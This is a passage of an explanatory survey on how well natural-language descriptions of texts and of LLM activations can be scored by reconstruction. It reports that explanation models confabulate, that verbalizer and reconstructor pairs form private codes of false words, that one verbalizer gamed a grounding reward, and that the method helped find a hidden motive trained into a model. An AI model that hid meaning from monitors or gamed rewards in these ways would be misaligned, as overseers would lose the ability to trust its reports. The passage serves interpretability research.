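If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the garbled string about stars saves about 17 bits more per document than GPT-4's sensible question. Across 100 prompts, a search that started from GPT-4's suggestion beat that suggestion 92% of the time. The original prompts beat almost everything, but the documents were generated from them, and a real dataset has no such original prompt.

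Testing these strings on a second model doesn't reliably expose them. The researchers gave 100 of them to other models and had GPT-4 rate the answers. It gave the top rating to 75 of the answers from Gemini Pro, 62 of its own and 36 from Claude 3 Haiku.

Some of the strings' effect comes from token position. Rakotonirina and colleagues studied 208 unreadable ten-token prompts that made Pythia 6.9B produce a particular continuation. They could delete about 20% of the tokens without changing the continuation. Other tokens were fillers, which they could swap for many unrelated tokens but couldn't delete. The last token mattered most and was often an ordinary lead-in, such as an opening quotation mark before a quotation. They found some similar effects in natural prompts, so part of a readable description's score probably has the same causes.

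Unreadable strings can also carry real content. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) asked models questions about passages written in a form that looks like noise to people. The models kept 82.0% of their original accuracy on one set of questions and 61.6% on another. Such strings could still be useful for compression, which Melamed and colleagues suggest as a use for their prompts, but they fail as descriptions because people can't read them.

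An obvious remedy is to reward readable prompts. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, argue that searches produce nonsense because they ignore how probable the prompt itself is. For an answer a and a prompt q, they minimise

$$-\log P(a \mid q) - \log P(q)$$

The second term is large for a string that no one would write. With base-2 logarithms, this term is also the number of bits needed to send the prompt, so the sum is the length of a two-part code.

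They tested this on 371 pairs of questions and answers with a small Llama model. The ordinary search found prompts that made the answers more probable than the real questions did, but the prompts were nonsense. When they added the second term to the same search and began from a random start, the prompts were still much less fluent than real questions. Their own method starts from a plausible question and repeatedly replaces, inserts or deletes tokens, accepting each change with a probability that depends on both terms. This method produced the most fluent prompts, and the answers were only slightly less probable than with the real questions.

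A penalty of this kind is weaker for a large dataset. A 15-token string from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes at most 225 bits to send if every token gets the same number of bits. At 17 bits per document, the garbled string about stars would save 1,700 bits more than GPT-4's question over 100 documents, so it would easily win under a two-part code. A stronger penalty comes at a price. When Melamed and colleagues added one to their search, the prompts became more readable, but they fitted the documents better than the unpenalised prompts only 30% of the time. (The formula in their paper has the wrong sign for this term and would reward unreadable prompts.)

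Bravansky and colleagues' method avoids most of this because GPT-4o writes all the candidates before scoring begins. The search can only choose among statements that already make sense, and it has 500 options for each place on the list, while a free search over ten-token strings has about 10⁴⁵. If the random errors in the scores were independent and normally distributed, the largest error in the free search would be about 14 standard deviations above the mean, compared with three among 500 candidates. The comparison is crude, but it shows how much more a free search can exploit errors in the score.

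This protection is only partial, because fluent candidates can still be trivial, share words with the texts or be false. The protection also weakens if the researcher shows GPT-4o the scores and asks for better candidates over many rounds, because GPT-4o then becomes part of the search. In that case, the researcher needs to test the final features on held-out texts that were not used in any round.

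### A protocol for checking selected features

These checks take little computation compared with the selection. Scoring 20 features on 250 held-out texts takes 5,000 runs of the model. Adding a placebo, three paraphrases and a second scorer model raises the total to about 50,000 runs, a third more than the 37,500 for a single round of selection in the earlier example.

1. Remove texts that the scorer model can continue from memory, and set aside half of the rest before writing any candidates.
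2. Have a model write the candidates without seeing any scores. Delete those that only make sense as a comparison or that name something nearly every text lacks.
3. Select features on the first half, using a placebo with the same length and layout as the comparison.
4. Check a sample of the marks for each selected feature by hand, and correct or drop features with many errors.
5. On the held-out half, score each feature on texts that have it and on similar texts that don't. Keep it only if the difference is at least two standard errors above zero.
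6. Score the remaining features again with three paraphrases, then without the words they share with the texts and without the first ten tokens.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 with a scorer model from another developer that didn't write any of the texts.
8. Group near-synonyms, and report how many bits each group saves alone and how many it adds to the rest of the list.

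## Must a description that allows reconstruction be true?

A description can make a text much easier to predict and still contain false claims. Suppose a text reviews a French cookbook from 1974. The description "is a review of a French cookbook from 1961" makes words such as "butter" and "recipe" more probable, and the wrong year does not worsen the score if the review never gives a date. The score covers the whole description, so the true claims can make up for the false ones.

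The best evidence on this problem comes from natural language autoencoders, which put a network's activations into words. One model describes an activation in English, a second rebuilds the activation from the description, and training rewards both for a close match. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduced the method. The descriptions usually identify the right activation, but many of their individual claims are false.

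### From an activation to words and back

Both models start as copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer takes in an activation where it would normally take in a word, and writes a few short passages about it. The reconstructor reads only these passages and produces a vector. Training lowers the average squared distance between this vector and the original activation:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}(z)\rVert^2$$

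Here h is the activation, z is the explanation and ĥ(z) is the vector the reconstructor produces from z. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the share of variance explained. This share is 0 for a reconstructor that always returns the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. Their versions for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This score measures the error in a vector rather than the perplexity of a text, so not every finding applies to bits saved. The verbalizer and reconstructor train together and can develop a shared code, whereas a scorer model has fixed weights. Anyone can check a claim about a text by reading the text, but nobody can check a claim about an activation that way. Both scores still share the main weakness, which is that a description earns credit for helping to recover its target without any check on whether each claim is true.

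Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that their objective does not require an explanation to be readable, or even to be related in meaning to the activation. To keep the explanations readable, they first train both models on Claude-written summaries of the text leading up to each activation, then penalise the verbalizer for moving far from that style. In some early runs without the summaries, reconstruction kept improving while the explanations turned into garbled text, much like the unreadable prompts that an unconstrained search finds.

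### More informative and still wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim that the explanations become more informative during training. They tested this with five tasks in which they knew what information the activation should contain, and scores rose on all five. Some gains were small, such as the rise from 83% to 86% on a classification task for the Claude Opus 4.6 version.

The explanations also contain many confabulations, which are false details that fit the topic. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation referred to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a real chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about the theme of a text were right more often than claims about names or quotations. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

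Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined four natural language autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open-weight models. A language model that read only the explanation could pick out the next 32 tokens of the text from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. But the text contradicted or didn't support 76% to 93% of the explanations' claims. In an example from their own autoencoder for Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B, the text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly says that a real name appears next to a stage name, but it gives three wrong names.

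The test only compares claims with the text. Some unsupported claims could therefore still correctly describe what the network predicts will come next, though that would not explain the invented names.

When Lek and colleagues trained new versions for three open-weight models, confabulation increased as reconstruction improved. This differs from the flat rate in the Anthropic paper, perhaps because the two studies used different models and counted claims differently. Neither result suggests that better reconstruction makes explanations more truthful.

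An experiment that Denamganaï describes in the October 2026 paper discussed below supports the same conclusion. Researchers began training one autoencoder with deliberately implausible descriptions. It ended up explaining almost as much of the variance as the ordinary version (68% versus 70%), although a language model judged far fewer of its claims plausible (0.7% versus 7.6%).

### Identifying an activation without describing it

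*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* gives a reason why a false description can still allow reconstruction. An explanation might link an activation to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and add that the network has decided to break bad news gently. The example words can be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector. If so, the claim about bad news adds nothing to the score, and replacing it with a false account of the activation's purpose would change the score only to the extent that the new wording shifted the reconstructed vector.

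*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tests this on the released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstructor receives a right and a wrong explanation, and the test is which one produces a vector closer to the real activation. In *identification*, the wrong explanation belongs to a different conversation. In *discrimination*, it is a copy of the right explanation with one claim changed, for example from "trademark" to "copyright".

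The right explanation won all 320 identification comparisons, eight for each of 40 conversations. In discrimination, it won 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 95% confidence interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%, so the result could be due to chance. Changing two or four claims didn't help much, and the rate stayed between 56% and 64% across all three versions of the test.

A one-token edit moves the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, but the reconstruction is about 22 degrees away from the true activation, and the edit moves it almost at right angles to that existing error. Similarly, someone standing 22 metres from a lamp post who steps 1.6 metres sideways ends up only about 0.06 metres further away. A false claim increased the error by only 0.06 degrees on average, whereas an explanation of another conversation increased it by about 24. A light paraphrase that kept every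 claim increased it by 1.78 degrees, so rewording true claims increased the error more than introducing a false one.

Denamganaï also checked whether the reconstructor could understand text from another author. When a model outside the pair reworded an explanation without changing its meaning, the typical damage was 2.1% of the damage from substituting another conversation's explanation. Unfamiliar wording therefore doesn't explain the poor discrimination.

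However, the test could make discrimination look worse than it is, because it assumes that the original explanation is true. Lek and colleagues found that the text contradicted or didn't support 92.6% of the claims from the released version for Qwen2.5-7B. If "trademark" was already wrong, changing it to "copyright" replaces one false claim with another, and there is no reason to expect a good reconstructor to do better with either. The papers used different texts and judges, so the figure may not apply exactly. Repeating the test only with claims that a person has confirmed against the conversation would show how much this matters.

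The confirmed results also come from only 35 conversations and one small model. Every changed claim was about the conversation rather than the network's own reasoning. The perfect identification score is weaker evidence than it seems, because a rough summary is usually enough to tell a conversation apart from unrelated ones.

### Which claims does the reconstruction depend on?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from explanations one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction got. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, which is some evidence that the score rewards truth. But deleting false claims related to the text also worsened it more than deleting unrelated false claims. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* takes this as a sign that the score depends on how close a claim is to the topic, and that true claims score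 well because they are usually the closest. Both trends were noisy, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves call the reconstructor only a weak check on single claims.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaced claims with false alternatives instead of deleting them. A claim counted as grounded if replacing it lowered the reconstruction score by more than a set amount. Of 1,517 specific claims from a released autoencoder, about 2% were grounded, with a range from 1.6% at the strictest threshold to 4.2% at the most lenient. The explanations still reconstructed well after paraphrasing, but not after Dingeto hid their content words, which suggests that the score depends mostly on the general topic.

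The 2% is a lower bound, because in a control the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The activation itself may also be part of the explanation. A simple classifier trained on the activations was about a third as good at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general topic. If the activation doesn't contain a name, a reconstruction score can't distinguish the right name from a wrong one.

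Grounded claims can also be false. Dingeto built artificial stories and market scenes from templates, so the correct content of every activation was known. In all five ordinary training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes: the verbalizer consistently used a false word, and the reconstructor learned which activation that word stood for. When a reconstructor from outside the pair was given the explanations, the share of coded claims that were grounded fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while the true claims remained grounded.

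### What the explanations are good for

The case for natural language autoencoders doesn't depend on every claim in their explanations being true. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, says the company's researchers read the explanations for themes and try to confirm important findings by other methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trust a claim more when it appears in the explanations of several nearby tokens, because they found such claims were more often true.

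This approach led the researchers to a real fault. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations referred to the user's supposed native language long before the model switched to it. The researchers then searched the training data and found English translations of foreign-language questions paired with untranslated answers.

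In another test, the researchers edited the explanation of an activation from a poem, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" along with related words. They then used the resulting change in the reconstructed vector to alter the network's activations. About half the time, the network ended its rhyme with words that fitted the edit. The explanation had therefore captured something that influenced the output, although a successful edit confirms only the claim they changed.

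Anthropic also tested whether the method helps find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. An automated investigator with access to the explanations found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% without them. The investigator did not have access to the model's training data in either case.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. The model did better with almost every wording of the question when it read four to eight explanations of its own activations than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the text already contained the information, and the explanations made it usable for the smaller model.

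These results fairly answer the claim that the explanations are worthless, but they don't show that any particular statement is true. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out, the advice to confirm a finding elsewhere works best where another method is available. It is less useful for claims about a network's hidden intentions, which are often the reason for using the explanations.

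### Replacing the best guess with a likelihood

Lek and colleagues changed the reward itself. With squared error, the reconstructor has to commit to one vector, and its best choice depends only on the average of the activations that fit the explanation. For activations and reconstructions of length 1, the lowest possible expected error is

$$2 - 2\,\lVert \mu(z) \rVert$$

where μ(z) is that average. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and the explanation correctly narrows this to east or west. East and west cancel out, so the average is zero and the expected error is 2, exactly as it was without the explanation. The verbalizer gets no credit for ruling out half the possibilities.

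A likelihood score would credit the explanation with 1 bit, because it doubles the probability of the true direction from 1/4 to 1/2. Lek and colleagues' method, Flow-NLA, approximates this kind of reward. The reconstructor receives the explanation and a copy of the activation with random noise added, and has to predict the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either north or east, the reconstructor can use the explanation to tell which. Adding up its errors over many noise levels gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the activation, apart from a term that doesn't depend on the explanation.

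The table compares Flow-NLA with the versions that Lek and colleagues trained on squared error:

| Network and reward | Contradicted or unsupported claims | Questions about the text answered correctly | Next passage identified | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, squared error | 83.7% | 79.7% | 97.6% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 80.3% | 96.6% | 0.99 |
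| Gemma 3 12B, squared error | 77.8% | 84.2% | 96.2% | 1.38 |
| Gemma 3 12B, Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 83.8% | 96.2% | 0.89 |
| Apertus 8B, squared error | 81.3% | 77.5% | 96.0% | 1.50 |
| Apertus 8B, Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 78.4% | 95.4% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA reduced confabulation by 9 to 17 percentage points, and the explanations remained about as informative. A reader's ability to predict from them whether the network would answer or refuse fell slightly for two of the three networks. The results depend on a single judge model, and Lek and colleagues caution that other differences between the runs could explain part of the improvement.

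Bits saved is already a difference in log-likelihood, so it doesn't have the east–west problem. But a likelihood isn't enough to make descriptions true, since more than 60% of the claims in Flow-NLA still lacked support. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their reward favours whatever helps predict the activation and may still encourage unsupported wording.

### Rewarding truth directly

After 500 ordinary rounds of training, Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for truth for the last 50. A language model compared the explanations with the text, rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. This made the claims substantially more accurate. Most other abilities didn't suffer, though the explanations became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had artificially added to the activations.

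When Bazzani and Mossing used this reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges, which is a safe way to avoid a penalty. Denamganaï makes the same point with the statement "the model is processing text", which is true of every activation and tells the reader nothing. A truth check rewards this kind of caution, so a useful method must also reward reconstruction, which favors detail even when some of it is wrong.

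Bazzani and Mossing also gave the verbalizer activations from several layers and earlier positions, which improved results on many of their tests. With more training, results on all their tests improved over the first 100 rounds. Reconstruction kept improving after that, but the explanations later became worse at revealing how a network had solved a mathematics problem and when a book was written.

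Dingeto instead changes the network under study. The method, RECAP, adds simple predictors during the network's training so that chosen facts remain easy to read from its activations. A separate classifier can then check what the verbalizer writes about those facts. On Pythia-160M, the classifier distinguished true from false claims with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without RECAP. When Dingeto edited explanations to include false claims but still score well on reconstruction, the classifier detected those claims with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.51 without RECAP.

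The network's language-modelling performance worsened only slightly, by about 0.01 nats per token. But someone has to choose the facts before training, and the verbalizer still stated them correctly less than half the time. RECAP mainly makes errors easier to catch. Another option, which Denamganaï proposes but hasn't yet tested, is to train the autoencoder on pairs of true and false explanations so that it has to tell them apart.

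### One false claim in ten

The same problem affects perplexity. Take an invented description of the cookbook review that makes ten claims, one of which is that the cookbook's author trained in Paris:

| Description | Bits saved |
|---|---|
| Ten true claims | 60 |
| The same, but with "Lyon" instead of "Paris" | 57 |
| The same, without the claim about the city | 55 |
| Only five of the true claims | 35 |
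| A description of another text | 10 |

The score easily distinguishes both ten-claim descriptions from the description of another text, but it barely distinguishes the true one from the one with an error. It also ranks the one with the error far above a shorter description that is entirely true. Someone who picks the highest-scoring description could therefore accept a false claim along with nine useful ones.

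Differences in wording can also easily hide a 3-bit difference. Suppose two people write the true and false versions separately, and their choice of words shifts each score at random with a standard deviation of 5 bits. If these shifts are independent and normally distributed, the true version scores higher only about 66% of the time. The same shifts would almost never reverse the 50-bit gap to the description of another text.

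Bayes's rule limits how much a feature can save, and it also determines which false claims an ideal scorer would penalise. If the text rules a claim out, the scorer gives the text a probability of zero when the claim is in the prompt, so the penalty is infinite. If the text has no bearing on a claim, the claim doesn't change the score, whether it is true or false. A real model penalises contradictions less, because it doesn't treat a description as certain. With "Lyon" in the prompt, it may still give high probability to words like "chef" and "France", so the false claim can save bits.

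### Scoring one claim at a time

Claim-by-claim scoring measures how much each statement adds while keeping the rest of the description the same. This removes the credit a false claim gets from the claims around it, along with most of the random differences in wording. In the example, this means checking whether including "Lyon" improves the score rather than whether 57 bits is a good score.

Deleting "Lyon" lowers the saving from 57 to 55 bits, so the false claim looks useful. Replacing it with "Paris" raises the saving to 60 bits, which shows that a better claim exists. Researchers should therefore test specific alternatives as well as deletion. Denamganaï's result shows that even a careful replacement test can give results close to chance when the score hardly responds to a single claim.

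Features of a dataset have an advantage here, because each one gets its own score over many texts. The advantage is smaller if a feature combines several claims. "Is a sarcastic review of a book" may save bits only because of the word "book", so a researcher should also score "is sarcastic" separately.

Scoring claims separately still doesn't test whether they are true. The false claim "Lyon" may go unnoticed unless somebody thinks to score "Paris" as an alternative, and an alternative that scores better can also be false. A true claim can fail to improve the score because another claim already covers it or because it leaves no trace in the text. Training on claim-level scores is also risky. When Dingeto rewarded a verbalizer for grounded claims, the verbalizer learned to raise its reward by merging and rearranging sentences, but a separate audit found no more grounded claims than before.

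A person or another model can check most claims about a text against the text itself, and use the score only to measure how useful each claim is. Claims about causes, such as "the reviewer is harsh because the author is a rival", are harder to check. The harshness may be clear from the wording, and describing it may save many bits, but neither the text nor the score may show the reason for it.
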